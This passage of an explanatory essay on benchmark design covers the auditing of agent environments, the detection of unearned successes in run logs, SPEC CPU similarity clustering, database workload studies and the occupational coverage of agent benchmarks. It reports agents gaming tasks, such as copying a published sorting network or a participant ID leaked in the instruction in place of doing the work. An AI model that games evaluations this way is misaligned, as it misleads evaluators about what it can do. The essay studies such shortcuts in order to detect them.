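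The auditor reported all of these problems but passed the environment "with moderate issues". Aggarwal and colleagues say the audit led to fixes before they included the environment in the benchmark. The auditor noticed the small data but did not treat it as a reason to reject the environment. A numerical threshold would be easier to enforce than the word "challenging". For example, designers could require that a random guess among the available records succeeds less than 5% of the time, which would rule out any choice between fewer than 21 equally likely answers.

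The auditor was also lenient about invented data. In a customer-management environment, it accepted made-up company names as realistic. It also found that the documentation listed 44 demonstration records and one extra, although the setup script had added six extra records, but it gave this mismatch its lowest severity rating.

Across ten programs, audits by a different model found an average of 2.1 more problems per environment than audits by the model that had created the environment. The additional problems were mostly of low or moderate severity. In an environment built on laboratory software, the model that had created it accepted the patient data as realistic. A different model read the script that loaded the data and found that the values were written directly into the code, although comments attributed them to the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and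 Prevention. Both kinds of audit caught the most obvious failure, an environment where three of the five tasks relied on data that no script had loaded.

### Reading the logs of successful runs

Kirgis and colleagues recommend reading logs as well, because a score doesn't show what the agent did to get it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* presents HackDetect, a method for finding successes that an agent didn't earn, and uses a sorting network as an example.

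A sorting network is a fixed series of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. For three numbers, you can compare the first with the second, the second with the third, and the first with the second again, swapping any pair that is in the wrong order. In one task from AutoLab, a benchmark of research tasks, agents must discover an efficient network for a longer list. But the task identifies a published network with 60 comparisons as the best possible, and one agent received full marks for submitting it.

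The submission looks fine because the network is correct, but the log contains no attempt to search for one. Copying a network would have been reasonable if the task had only asked for a good one. HackDetect has a language model answer whether the benchmark made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it, and whether the result earned credit. The model must cite evidence for each answer, and it counts the score as misleading only if all three answers are yes. It doesn't count a run in which the agent opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it.

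The method flagged 331 of 494 successful runs (67%) on a set of science problems, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. On 53 runs that people had labelled, it missed 9 of 38 such copies and raised two false alarms, so the true share may be higher.

Logs alone don't expose every shortcut. In one experiment, a program had to work out from data which variables influence which others. The data generator always listed causes before their effects. A method that considered only earlier variables as possible causes scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without that restriction. The code looked like an ordinary way to narrow a search, so a reviewer also had to know how the generator ordered the variables to recognise the shortcut.

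Aggarwal and colleagues also checked about 3,000 runs by Gemini 3 Flash for signs that the agent had bypassed the intended work. The checker flagged 21 high-scoring runs, and people agreed on 15. In one, the agent had to use data from a psychology experiment to identify and exclude a fake participant. The instruction happened to include the participant's ID, so the agent excluded that ID without using the data to find it. It scored 90 out of 100 on the main checklist.

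### What an audit of failures leaves out

Auditors often start with failed runs, because low scores attract more suspicion than high ones. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) reports on 150 failed runs from five benchmarks in which agents use websites or desktop software. Two language models judged every run, and two groups of people judged 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

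They found that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task, and in the other seven the task was broken. For example, one task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

Dong and colleagues point out that their sample can't show how many successes were false. For example, WebArena accepted a wrong travel time and empty replies to some questions, but it looks too strict in their sample because they found that it had wrongly failed 5 of 23 runs.

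An audit limited to failures can only push scores up. Let *S* be the recorded score, *a* the share of passes that the agent didn't earn, and *b* the share of failures in which it had done the task. The corrected score is

*S*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *S*) *b*

Suppose an agent scores 60% and *b* is 10.7%, the share that Dong and colleagues found. If the auditors ignore *a*, they get a corrected score of 64%. If a fifth of the passes were unearned, the corrected score would be 52%.

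### Choosing which successes to read

Auditors can't read every successful log, so they should start with one per task, since a fault is usually in the task rather than in a single run. For Terminal-Bench, that means at most 89 logs.

The successful run with the fewest steps is a good one to review. In the online shop, a legitimate refund takes at least two tool calls, one to search for the order and one to refund it, so an agent that passed with a single call can't have searched. Auditors can estimate the minimum number of calls from the reference solution. A short log isn't proof of a shortcut, because a capable agent may put a whole program into one command.

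Successes by weak models are also worth reading, especially on tasks that stronger models fail. A weak model is more likely to pass only because the task is easy, whereas a strong one may do all the work even when a shortcut is available. Weak models also have fewer successes to read. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that Aggarwal and colleagues tested, passed 1.6% of their tasks. Some of those passes will be luck, so auditors should rerun the model on those tasks before looking for faults in them.

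A third group is runs that passed even though the agent ran out of time. In Buchanan and colleagues' data, 11.8% of the runs that timed out still passed. Some of those agents may have finished the task and been checking their work when time ran out, but others may have passed with incomplete work.

These choices make it more likely that auditors will find faults, but they can't show how common faults are, because the auditors picked the most suspicious runs. For that they need a random sample of successes. If they read *n* random successes and find no unearned ones, they can be 95% confident that the true share is below

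1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is roughly 3/*n*. After 60 clean logs, the limit is about 5%. After ten, it is still 26%.

When a log reveals a shortcut, auditors can turn that shortcut into a baseline agent. For instance, if an agent passed by refunding the first order in the database, auditors can write a short script that always does this and run it on every refund task. The script's score shows how many other tasks have the same fault, including tasks that every agent in the logs did properly.

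## How processor designers measure whether test programs resemble each other

An audit can remove every faulty task from a benchmark and still leave a hundred sound tasks that test much the same thing. Detecting this overlap requires comparing the tasks with each other. Processor designers developed a way to do this for SPEC CPU, a series of test suites.

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes suites of real programs, such as a compiler, a file compressor and a climate model. A processor's score depends on how fast it runs them. The first suite, released in 1989, had ten programs, and the newest, which SPEC (2026) announced in May, has 52.

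Designers also run these programs in simulation to evaluate chips that don't exist yet. Detailed simulation is so slow that researchers often run only part of a suite. They therefore want to know which programs behave alike, and whether the suite covers the range of behaviour found in real programs.

### Describing a program without timing it

Running times are a poor basis for comparing programs, because they depend on the chip as well as the program. In 2006, Joshi, Phansalkar and colleagues, in *Measuring Benchmark Similarity Using Inherent Program Characteristics*, used 29 properties of the programs themselves. They recorded the instructions each program executed and measured:

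- the shares of instructions that calculate, access memory or branch (decide which instruction comes next)
- how the branches behave, for example how often they jump backwards to repeat a loop
- how many instructions separate the calculation of a value from its use, since longer gaps let a chip work on more instructions at once
- how soon the program returns to the same data
- how soon it returns to the same instructions

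All of these depend on the compiler and on the set of instructions the chip understands, but not on the chip's internal design, such as the size of its cache (a small, fast memory for recently used data).

### A worked example with four programs

*Four Generations of SPEC CPU Benchmarks*, by Phansalkar, Joshi and colleagues, includes the raw measurements. The table shows three properties of four programs from the CPU2000 suite. Applu and mgrid solve equations from physics, parser analyses English sentences, and gcc is a compiler.

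| Program | Branches | Memory accesses | Values used more than 32 instructions later |
|---|---|---|---|
| applu | 0.3% | 38.2% | 59.2% |
| mgrid | 0.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| parser | 15.5% | 34.8% | 16.6% |
| gcc | 10.7% | 53.3% | 24.1% |
| Mean | 6.7% | 40.8% | 37.8% |
| Standard deviation | 6.6 | 7.3 | 17.9 |

The first step is to put the properties on a common scale. Otherwise the last column, which varies most, would dominate the comparison. Phansalkar, Joshi and John, in *Analysis of Redundancy and Application Balance in the SPEC CPU2006 Benchmark Suite*, standardise each property so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

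*z* = (value − mean) / standard deviation

For gcc's memory accesses, this gives (53.3 − 40.8) / 7.3, or about 1.7.

The next problem is that some properties measure nearly the same thing. Here, programs with many branches have few long gaps between calculating a value and using it, and the correlation between the two properties is −0.98. Using both as they stand would count one difference twice. Principal component analysis replaces the original properties with new variables, called components, that are uncorrelated with each other. Each component is a weighted sum of the standardised properties, and the first captures as much of the variation between programs as possible. If *b*, *m* and *g* are the standardised values for branches, memory accesses and long gaps, the first two components are

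*C*<sub>1</sub> = 0.67*b* + 0.31*m* − 0.68*g*

*C*<sub>2</sub> = −0.27*b* + 0.95*m* + 0.17*g*

*C*<sub>1</sub> captures 70% of the variation and *C*<sub>2</sub> almost 30%, so a third component would add very little. A program with a high *C*<sub>1</sub> makes many decisions and uses its results soon after computing them, while one with a low *C*<sub>1</sub> does long stretches of arithmetic that a chip can work on in parallel. *C*<sub>2</sub> mostly reflects how often the program accesses memory.

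| Program | *C*<sub>1</sub> | *C*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| applu | −1.57 | 0.13 |
| mgrid | −1.32 | −0.14 |
| parser | 1.44 | −1.32 |
| gcc | 1.45 | 1.33 |

The last steps are to group nearby programs into clusters and pick one from each. Applu and mgrid are 0.36 apart, whereas the next closest pair, parser and gcc, are 2.65 apart. With three clusters, applu and mgrid share one, and parser and gcc each have their own. Applu, parser and gcc can then represent all four programs, as long as applu counts twice in any average.

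With more programs, the designers need an algorithm to find the clusters. Joshi and colleagues used k-means, which places *k* centres, assigns each program to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its programs, and repeats. They tried 100 random starting positions for each *k*, and used a statistical score of how well the clusters fit the data to choose *k*. They then picked the program closest to the centre of each cluster.

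Real data needs more components. Phansalkar and colleagues kept four components for 60 programs from the first four suites, which together captured 82.8% of the variation. The most important one accounted for 47.6% of the variation and measured how many instructions a chip could work on at once. The others reflected how soon programs reuse data, how much they access memory and how they branch.

### How much of a suite repeats itself

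Phansalkar and colleagues defined the redundancy of a suite as

1 − (number of clusters / number of programs)

The 22 CPU2000 programs they measured fell into 10 clusters, which gives a redundancy of 54.5%. The figure depends on which properties are measured and how the programs are clustered. Joshi and colleagues sorted the same 22 programs into 8 clusters, which would give 64%.

A suite with low redundancy can still have large gaps in coverage. The 1989 suite had a redundancy of 14.3%, but its programs appeared in only six of the 10 clusters. CPU2000 was more redundant but covered all 10.

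To check that their eight representative programs could stand in for the suite, Joshi and colleagues used them to estimate its average number of instructions per clock cycle on two simulated chips. They weighted each program by the size of its cluster, and the estimates were within 5% of the true average. The programs used most often in published papers gave errors of 15% and 23%. Three of these popular programs, parser, twolf and vortex, came from the same cluster, while other clusters had none. The popular programs were also unweighted, which explains part of their larger errors.

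Panda, Song and colleagues repeated the exercise for CPU2017 in *Wait of a Decade*. That suite's 43 programs form four groups, and they picked three from each, or 28% of the suite. The table shows the average error in predicting a group's overall score from its three chosen programs, alongside the errors from two random selections.

| Group | Programs | Chosen three | Random selections |
|---|---|---|---|
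| Integer, speed | 10 | under 1% | 28.2% and 23.4% |
| Integer, throughput | 10 | 7% | 22.4% and 21.7% |
| Floating-point, speed | 10 | 3% | 49.7% and 25.6% |
| Floating-point, throughput | 13 | 4.5% | 39.1% and 27.1% |

This is the basis for their claim of at least 93% accuracy, but that figure is for averages, and the error for one computer was 12.9%. The suite was also new, so they had few published scores to test against. Still, the gap between the chosen and random selections is large enough to suggest that most of the programs add little to the overall score.

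However, redundant programs affect what a score means. Seven of the CPU2000 programs were in one cluster, and gcc had a cluster to itself. In an unweighted average, the behaviour those seven share counts seven times as much as gcc's.

### Programs that only look alike

Most processors have built-in counters for events such as cache misses, which happen when the data a program needs isn't in the cache. Reading these counters is much faster than analysing every instruction. In *Comparing Benchmarks Using Key Microarchitecture-Independent Characteristics*, Hoste and Eeckhout needed about four days of machine time to collect counter readings for 122 combinations of program and input, but 110 days to measure 47 properties of the programs themselves.

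They found that 41.1% of all pairs of programs looked similar on the counters but were very different underneath. One such pair was bzip2, which compresses files, and blast, which searches for similar proteins. The two used very different amounts of data and code, so a new chip with a different cache could speed up one much more than the other.

The 41.1% depends heavily on the threshold Hoste and Eeckhout chose. They called two programs similar if the distance between them was at most a fifth of the largest distance observed. At that threshold, 98% of all pairs differed in their underlying characteristics, so almost any pair that looked similar on the counters would count as misleading. The correlation between the two sets of distances is a better summary, and it was only 0.46. The counters contain some information about how alike two programs are, but not enough to rely on.

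Gcc can seem unimportant for the same reason. An earlier study compared programs by their speeds on many computers and ranked gcc among the least distinctive, because most machines sped it up by similar amounts. But Joshi and colleagues found gcc to be one of the most unusual programs in the suite, because it takes so long to return to the same instructions.

One remedy is to read the counters on several very different machines. Phansalkar, Joshi and John used five machines for CPU2006, whose programs run so long that measuring the programs' own properties would have taken far more time than reading counters. Panda and colleagues used seven. Hoste and Eeckhout instead reduced the 47 properties to eight that preserved most of the distances between programs. Measuring those eight took 37 days.

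### Using the method on agent tasks

The same steps could show whether the tasks in an agent benchmark repeat each other. Suppose the online shop described at the start has four tasks. The table uses invented numbers to describe what each task requires.

| Task | Orders to search | Tool calls needed | Calls that change data | Calls that return an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a cracked kettle | 4,000 | 2 | 50% | 0% |
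| Refund a parcel that never arrived | 4,000 | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| Find a customer who paid twice | 4,000 | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| Cancel 15 orders for a recalled toaster | 4,000 | 16 | 94% | 0% |

The two refunds have different stories but require the same work, so they would share a cluster. A benchmark with 50 such refunds might look varied to a reader while testing little more than a single refund would. Subject labels are no better a guide to similarity. When Joshi and colleagues analysed programs for small embedded computers, the six car-related ones fell into four of the five clusters.

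Evaluation designers should take the numbers from the fixtures and the reference solution rather than from one agent's log, because the number of steps in a log depends on the agent, just as cache misses depend on the chip. Pass rates also depend on the agent. An agent might pass half its attempts both at a task with a difficult search and at one where a tool fails midway. The tasks would look equally hard, but a model that was better only at searching would improve only on the first. Designers who have only scores should at least compare the tasks using several very different agents.

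They should also look at the raw table before standardising it. Every task above has 4,000 orders and no errors, so those two columns have a standard deviation of zero. The formula would divide by zero, so the usual solution is to drop them. But a column that never changes can be the clearest sign of degenerate data. In MedAgentBench, for instance, the share of well-formed orders that return an error would be zero in every task, because the simulated server accepts them all.

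A few huge values in a column can also distort the comparison. In Phansalkar and colleagues' data, one measure of how long programs take to return to the same data ranges from 42 for equake to 6.4 million for mcf. Record counts in agent tasks could vary almost as much, from one order to hundreds of thousands of medical entries. Taking logarithms first would stop the largest task from dominating.

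The result also depends on which properties the designers choose. When Joshi and colleagues used only the properties related to data, gcc, which had been in a cluster of its own, shared one with mesa, a graphics program. Similarly, two refund tasks with identical rows may differ in whether the shop's policy allows the refund. Adding a column for that would separate them.

Removing every repeated task would be a mistake, though. A processor takes about the same time whenever it runs the same program, but an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. Ten similar refund tasks therefore give a more reliable estimate than one of how well an agent handles refunds. Reporting a separate score for each cluster would keep that benefit without letting the largest cluster dominate the total.

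### What a suite cannot reveal about real use

Clustering can show that a suite has many programs of one kind and few of another, but not which kind people run more often. Phansalkar, Joshi and John warn against assuming that a representative subset has the same mix of programs as real workloads. If nine out of ten real jobs resemble gcc, a subset with one program per cluster will give those jobs far too little weight.

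To find out whether a test suite is missing something, researchers have to compare it with outside programs. CPU2006 had no programs for designing electronic circuits, and critics asked whether this was a weakness. Phansalkar, Joshi and John took two such programs from CPU2000 and measured them in the same way. Both behaved similarly to programs already in CPU2006, one for finding paths and one for compressing files. Leaving out circuit design had therefore not created an obvious gap in the behaviour the suite covers, as far as two older programs can show.

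The newest suite still needs this kind of comparison. SPEC says the suite's programs represent "the broadest spectrum of real-world use cases", and 38 of the 52 are new. Yet in early tests by the technology site ServeTheHome, the relative performance of current processors was much the same as on the previous suite. This could mean that the new programs place similar demands on a processor to the old ones, or that the differences cancel out when scores are averaged.

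A program's performance can also depend on how many copies of it are running. In *Performance Characterization of SPEC CPU®2026 on AMD EPYC™ 9755 Processor*, Kashyap, Ramanathan and Bhattacharya (2026) compared single copies of the new programs with enough copies to fill a server chip. Some programs that ran efficiently alone slowed down when copies had to compete for the same parts of the chip. A designer who measured only single copies would have missed this slowdown, which matters because servers usually run many jobs at once.

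Panda and colleagues did find a gap when they added outside programs to CPU2017. Cassandra, a widely used database, behaved very differently from everything in the suite, mainly because of how it fetches its instructions. But the requests to Cassandra came from another benchmark, the Yahoo! Cloud Serving Benchmark, not from a log of real users' requests.

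## Database benchmarks compared with logs of real use

Companies that run databases in the cloud log what customers ask their systems to do, a kind of record that processor designers lacked. Several have published statistics from their logs, and researchers have compared these statistics with the standard benchmarks.

### What TPC-H and TPC-DS contain

Analytical databases answer questions about large amounts of data, such as how much a company sold in each region last year. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body, publishes the two standard tests of these databases' speed. TPC-H has 22 queries and eight tables about an invented wholesaler's customers, orders and parts. TPC-DS models a retailer and has more complicated queries, which read nine tables on average, compared with four in TPC-H.

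A program generates the benchmark's data at whatever size the tester chooses. It follows simple rules so that the queries behave in much the same way at every size. *Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of orders in TPC-H, which contain one to seven items, with each number equally likely. In a real business, most customers might order one or two items and a few might order hundreds.

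### Why evenly spread data makes estimates easy

Before a database runs a query, its optimiser chooses the order and method for combining the tables. To choose well, it needs to estimate how many rows each step will produce. Most optimisers assume that values are evenly spread and that columns are independent, so that knowing a row's value in one column doesn't help predict its value in another.

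Suppose a table lists 10,000 cars of 10 makes and 50 models, and someone asks for all the Honda Accords. Under these assumptions, one car in 10 is a Honda and one in 50 is an Accord, so the estimate is

10,000 × 1/10 × 1/50 = 20

If a program filled the table by drawing each car's make and model separately at random, the table would contain about 20 Honda Accords, as estimated, along with some Toyota Accords. In a real table every Accord is a Honda, so filtering by make as well as model removes no more rows than filtering by model alone. If one car in 50 is an Accord, the table contains 200 of them, ten times the estimate. If one in 10 is, it contains 1,000, or 50 times the estimate.

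For *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?* (2015), Leis, Gubichev and colleagues measured such errors in five database systems. They wrote 113 queries on real data from the film website IMDb. All five systems routinely produced estimates that were wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, 16% of estimates were wrong by a factor of at least 10 after the query had combined two tables. This rose to 32% after three tables and 52% after four, because each estimate builds on the one before. On three of the larger TPC-H queries, by contrast, PostgreSQL's estimates were mostly close to the truth.

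If the optimiser underestimates the number of rows, it can choose a method that is fast only for small tables. One such method compares every row of one table with every row of another, which takes 400 comparisons for two tables of 20 rows each but a million for two tables of 1,000. With its own estimates, PostgreSQL took at least ten times as long on about one film query in ten as it did when the researchers gave it the correct row counts.

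Wrong estimates don't always do this much damage. When Leis and colleagues turned off the risky method and fixed a problem with the sizes of in-memory tables, fewer than 4% of the queries took more than twice as long as with correct counts. The share rose to about 40% when they added more indexes, which give the optimiser more chances to choose a bad method.

TPC-H data is degenerate as a test of an optimiser's estimates because the program that generates the data makes the optimiser's assumptions true. The data can still be a good test of how fast a database carries out a query plan, and Leis and colleagues recommend it for that.

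Their film queries fixed the degeneracy but weren't representative of real use. One of the researchers, then an undergraduate, wrote them by hand, and the 2025 retrospective does not claim that they resemble real workloads. It also reports that estimates tend to be too low for these queries and too high for a newer benchmark called SQLStorm. Researchers need logs of real use to find out what people ask.

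### Three samples of real use

The first of three large comparisons was *Get Real*, by Vogelsgesang, Haubenschild and colleagues at Tableau (2018), whose software turns data into charts and writes the necessary queries automatically. *Why TPC Is Not Enough* (van Renen, Horn and colleagues, 2024) covers Amazon Redshift, a cloud database service. *Workload Insights From The Snowflake Data Cloud* (Szlang, Bress and colleagues, 2025) covers Snowflake, a competitor of Redshift.

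| | Tableau | Redshift | Snowflake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 62,000 workbooks from a free public website | One month of statistics from customers' databases | 667 million queries from one week in one region |
| Source of the queries | Tableau's charts | All kinds of use | Popular tools for reports and dashboards |
| Main limitation | Includes many small "toy" projects | The researchers could not read the queries | Leaves out the loading and preparation of data |

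All three samples contain a lot of text. In Tableau's sample, 49% of values were text, often because people had stored dates or yes-or-no answers that way. In Redshift, 52% of columns held variable-length text, compared with 21% in TPC-H. The gap is partly due to TPC-H's many fixed-length text columns. With those included, text columns make up 54% of the total in Redshift and 48% in TPC-H.

Benchmarks and real use differ more in how queries use text. TPC-H links its tables only through whole numbers, whereas real tables are often linked through country codes or product names. Text made up 46% of the columns that linked tables in Snowflake, compared with 17% in TPC-DS, and 58% of the columns that queries used to filter rows, compared with 22%. Comparing text takes more computation than comparing numbers, especially if "Paris" and "PARIS" must be treated as equal.

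The samples differ in how often users change data. In Redshift, 39% of queries added, changed or deleted data, and they took up 67% of the running time. In TPC-H, reading takes up 92% of the time, even when testers include the insertions and deletions that most leave out. Only 2% of the Snowflake statements changed rows, but this is because Szlang and colleagues deliberately excluded data loading; a log of real use represents only the uses that its collectors included.

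In half of Redshift's clusters (the groups of machines that run a customer's database), about 80% or more of the queries were exact copies of earlier ones, for example because a dashboard refreshed every few minutes. By contrast, no query repeats in a single run of TPC-H.

Values in real databases were much less evenly spread than those in benchmarks. Van Renen and colleagues measured how far the spacing of values in each column departed from an even spread. This factor never exceeded 2 in TPC-H and reached 500 in TPC-DS, but was far higher in some customers' tables. TPC-H has no missing values, while some Redshift columns were more than 99% empty. In Snowflake, 13% of filters removed every row and 19% removed none, compared with 3% and 1% in TPC-DS.

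Benchmarks differ most from real use at the extremes. On Redshift, 62% of real queries finished within a tenth of a second. Queries that ran for more than ten minutes made up less than 0.1% of the total but used 41% of the running time. On the same service, every TPC-H query took between one second and ten minutes. A few Snowflake queries joined tables more than 1,000 times, while no TPC-DS query has more than 30 joins.

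Tableau's longest query had 6.7 megabytes of text, compared with about 1.4 kilobytes for the longest in TPC-H. The Tableau query ran on a table of only 41,000 rows. Preparing the query would have taken Tableau's database days before engineers changed the system to recognise repeated calculations, which cut the time to seconds. Enlarging the tables in TPC-H would not have exposed this problem, because the queries stay the same length.

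Copying real use exactly would fill a benchmark with requests that require almost no work. In Snowflake, 60% of the queries that both sorted rows and limited their number had a limit of zero rows, which software uses to learn the names of a table's columns. Like the commands that print the current directory in the NASA log, these queries reveal little about how well a system handles hard ones. Designers have to decide whether to weight queries by how often they occur or by how much time they take. Redshift's slowest queries would make up less than 0.1% of the test if weighted by frequency and 41% if weighted by time.

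### Building a workload from a trace without the queries

To help others build better benchmarks, van Renen and colleagues released Redset, a three-month log of real use from 400 Redshift databases. For privacy, it omits the customers' data and the text of their queries, so nobody can replay it directly.

*Redbench* (Wehrstein, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) uses the trace as a pattern for new queries on public data. Three rows from its simplified example show what one can still learn from a trace.

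| Time | Type | Tables read | Table changed | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pm | Read | 0 and 1 | None | a62e |
| 6 pm | Insert | 0 and 3 | 1 | 73b9 |
| 7 pm | Read | 0 and 1 | None | a62e |

The first and last rows have the same fingerprint, a code computed from the query's text, so they are the same query. If the database had saved the answer at 4 pm, it could not safely reuse that answer at 7 pm, because the insertion at 6 pm changed one of the tables.

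Redbench can turn such rows into runnable queries in two ways. One, the matching method, picks a query from an existing benchmark for each read in the trace, choosing one that combines a similar number of tables, relative to the rest of the benchmark. If a fingerprint repeats, it reuses the same query. If only the set of tables repeats, it keeps the query's structure and changes the values.

The generation method creates new queries by pairing the most heavily read tables in the trace with the largest tables in the public data and finding a path that links the tables each query needs. It adds filters so that each query reads about as much data as the original did. It also generates insertions, updates and deletions, and keeps all queries in their original order.

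Wehrstein and colleagues tested both methods on a trace of 36,000 queries from one customer's database, using the IMDb data. For comparison, they made a simple workload from two traditional benchmarks. It had as many different reads as the trace, but ran them in a fixed rotation and changed the data at regular intervals.

| Workload | Reads that repeated an earlier one | Repeats whose tables had not changed, as a share of all reads |
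|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 73% | 72% |
| Redbench, generation | 79% | 73% |
| Redbench, matching | 98% | 97% |
| Traditional queries in rotation | 74% | 0% |

The rotation has almost the right number of repeats, but they come at the wrong times. It runs about 6,400 different reads before repeating any of them. By then, roughly 2,800 changes have occurred, and at least one has always affected a table the query reads. In the real trace, repeats often came soon after the original query. Earlier systems for building workloads from traces matched totals such as processor time, but they did not deliberately reproduce such repeats.

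Redbench also matches the timing of the queries and the mix of reads and changes, but it copies both from the trace, so the match is not evidence of success. It also checks its generated reads to avoid empty results, which makes the workload less realistic because real queries often find nothing. There is a good reason for the check, since a database that notices early that there is nothing to find can skip most of the work. There is also a good reason to exclude empty results from text-to-SQL tests, where they let wrong queries pass.

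### A benefit that the traditional queries hid

Many cloud databases use result caching, which means they save the answers to recent queries and return them when the same query is run again. Wehrstein and colleagues measured how much this sped up four commercial systems.

With the traditional queries in rotation, result caching made none of the four systems more than 1.08 times as fast. With Redbench's generated queries, the same unchanged systems became 1.10 to 2.00 times as fast. An engineer who had only the first test would reasonably conclude that result caching was not worth building, and would miss a real benefit.

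Redbench's matching method errs in the other direction, with too much repetition. Of its reads, 98% were repeats, compared with 73% in the trace. Caching produced even larger speedups with this method, from 2.12 to 2.98, which Wehrstein and colleagues therefore treat as an upper bound.

One system can save the results of individual filters as well as whole answers. This shortened the running time by 35% on the matched queries but made the system slower on the less regular generated queries, probably because it had to keep checking whether changes had made the saved results invalid.

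The generated workload may still overstate how much caching helps real customers. Van Renen and colleagues found that about 80% of Redshift queries were repeats, but the cache answered only about 20% of all queries. Some repeats missed the cache because Redshift had not saved the earlier answer, and about a quarter of these used functions, such as one that returns today's date, whose results can change even when the tables don't. Redbench can't reproduce this because its trace lacks the text of the queries.

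### Different queries can leave the same trace

In *Cloud Analytics Benchmarking* (2026), Georgoulakis Misegiannis, Steinert and colleagues show that different queries can produce nearly identical measurements in such a trace. They constructed one such pair, in which one query combines two tables and the other combines five. The measurements also depend on what else is running on the machine. When they ran four copies of a query at once instead of one, the median running time rose from 3.3 to 10.7 seconds.

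They then tested two other systems that build queries from measurements, using TPC-H so that they could check the results against known queries. The first, PBench, chose from a pool that included the original queries, yet it replaced 4 of the 22 with queries of a different structure, including one that joined eight tables and was replaced by one that joined two.

The second, ResQ, used a language model to write 58 new queries. Georgoulakis Misegiannis and colleagues described each query by 27 features and used these to measure how far apart the queries were. Each new query was closest to one of only four of the 22 originals, and 44 were closest to the same one. ResQ had padded queries with pointless calculations, such as the sine of a supplier's identification number, to reach the target processor time. A system that recognised and skipped this padding would look faster without being any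 better at real work.

These tests did not include Redbench, but its queries are generated from a similarly limited record. Redbench is therefore a more convincing test of features that depend on when queries repeat, such as caching, than of features that depend on how each query is written.

Georgoulakis Misegiannis and colleagues suggest that companies add details of each query's structure to their traces without revealing the query's text. They also suggest starting from a known job, such as loading a shop's data and building a sales dashboard, and recording the queries that ordinary software produces while doing it.

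### Users stop asking for what does not work

Even a complete log will contain few queries of the kinds the database handles badly, because people rewrite them, use another program or give up. In *Survivorship Bias in Industrial Database Workloads*, Marcus, Tao and colleagues compare this to a problem from the Second World War. Analysts deciding where to armour planes had data on bullet holes only from planes that returned. The areas undamaged on those planes needed armour most, because planes hit there had not come back.

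A direct test would be to slow down one kind of query on purpose and see whether customers stopped using it. A company is unlikely to agree to this, so Marcus and colleagues looked for natural experiments instead.

The first comparison covered eight companies' databases. Some take much longer than others to start a query they haven't seen before, which discourages people from trying new ones. If users adapt to this, the slow-starting databases should have more repeated queries, and they did. The typical weekly share of repeats ranged from 58% to 75%, and differences in starting time accounted for 64% of the variation between companies. With only eight companies, chosen because their data was available, this is suggestive at best. People with repetitive work may also have chosen the slow-starting databases. Most queries were repeats even on the fastest-starting databases, so slow starts don't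 fully explain the repetition.

The other test came from a summer intern's project in the 2010s, which made one company's database much faster at rollups, queries that calculate totals by year, month and day at once. Only about 2% of customers used rollups before the change, so an engineer who relied on the log would probably have worked on something else. Within 16 weeks of the release, about 6% did. Some may have started because they read about rollups in the release notes, but even so, usage in the old log was too low an estimate of how many people would find them useful.

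Marcus and colleagues consider real traces far better than invented workloads, but they warn against treating a trace as a fixed description of what users need. Engineers improve whatever is common in the log, and users then do more of it. In their slides, *Survivorship bias? in my database workload?*, they describe a customer's repeated query as a certificate of "good enough".

The same bias could affect a benchmark built from logs of agent use. Suppose that out of every 100 customers who contact the online shop, 60 want a refund and 40 want an exchange. The shop's agent succeeds at 90% of refunds but only 30% of exchanges. Before long, 30 of the 40 customers who want an exchange phone the shop instead. The log now contains 60 refunds and 10 exchanges, and the agent's score on a benchmark with that mix is

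(60 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.3) / 70 = 81%

On the mix of tasks that customers want, the current agent's success rate would be 66%. The benchmark also understates improvement. A new agent that succeeds 90% of the time on each task would gain only 9 points on the benchmark, but 24 points on the mix customers want. If the shop used the benchmark to decide whether the new agent was worth its price, it might well keep the old one.

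The shop could correct the mix by counting the exchanges its staff arrange by phone. It would also need to turn some of those calls into test tasks, because the ten customers who still ask the agent for an exchange may have the simplest requests.

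## Agent benchmarks compared with the work agents are used for

Few makers of agent benchmarks have logs of real use like those of Redshift and Snowflake, so some researchers have compared benchmark tasks with public statistics on the jobs people do. Others compare records of test runs with records of real runs, which is more detailed but requires access to the real records.

### Sorting tasks by occupation

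In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used O*NET, a US government database that describes work in 1,016 occupations. They arranged its contents in two trees. One starts with 23 job families, such as legal work, and branches into occupations and their typical tasks. The other ends in 41 work activities, such as getting information or working with computers, which they call skills.

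GPT-5 placed each benchmark task. It was given the task's instruction and a list of all the paths through a tree, and was told to pick every path that applied. A refund at the online shop, for example, might go under customer service in the first tree and under both getting information and working with computers in the second.

The 43 benchmarks in the study contain 72,342 tasks, but three benchmarks account for two thirds of them, and many tasks in the larger benchmarks are very similar. GPT-5 therefore sorted only a sample of 10,288 tasks. It found a valid place in the job tree for 91.2% of the sample and in the skill tree for 95.5%.

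The paper gives two accounts of how people checked these results. In the main text, two people checked 90 tasks, and agreement was 90.9% for jobs and 89.3% for skills. In the appendix, three graduate students checked 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with 92% and 93% of the model's choices. The students graded those choices instead of sorting the tasks themselves, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to choose the same one independently. Some tasks also fit more than one category. For example, building a music recommendation system could count as media work or as programming.

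### What the benchmarks leave out

The great majority of benchmark tasks come from computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 7.6% of US workers. Several other job families get very few tasks, even though people in them do most of their work on computers.

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
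| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

A benchmark can have many tasks and still cover few kinds of work. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, all about resolving reported problems in open-source software, and they touch only 3 of the 23 families in the job tree (13.0%). GDPval has 220 tasks but touches 11 families, and all 43 benchmarks together touch 13.

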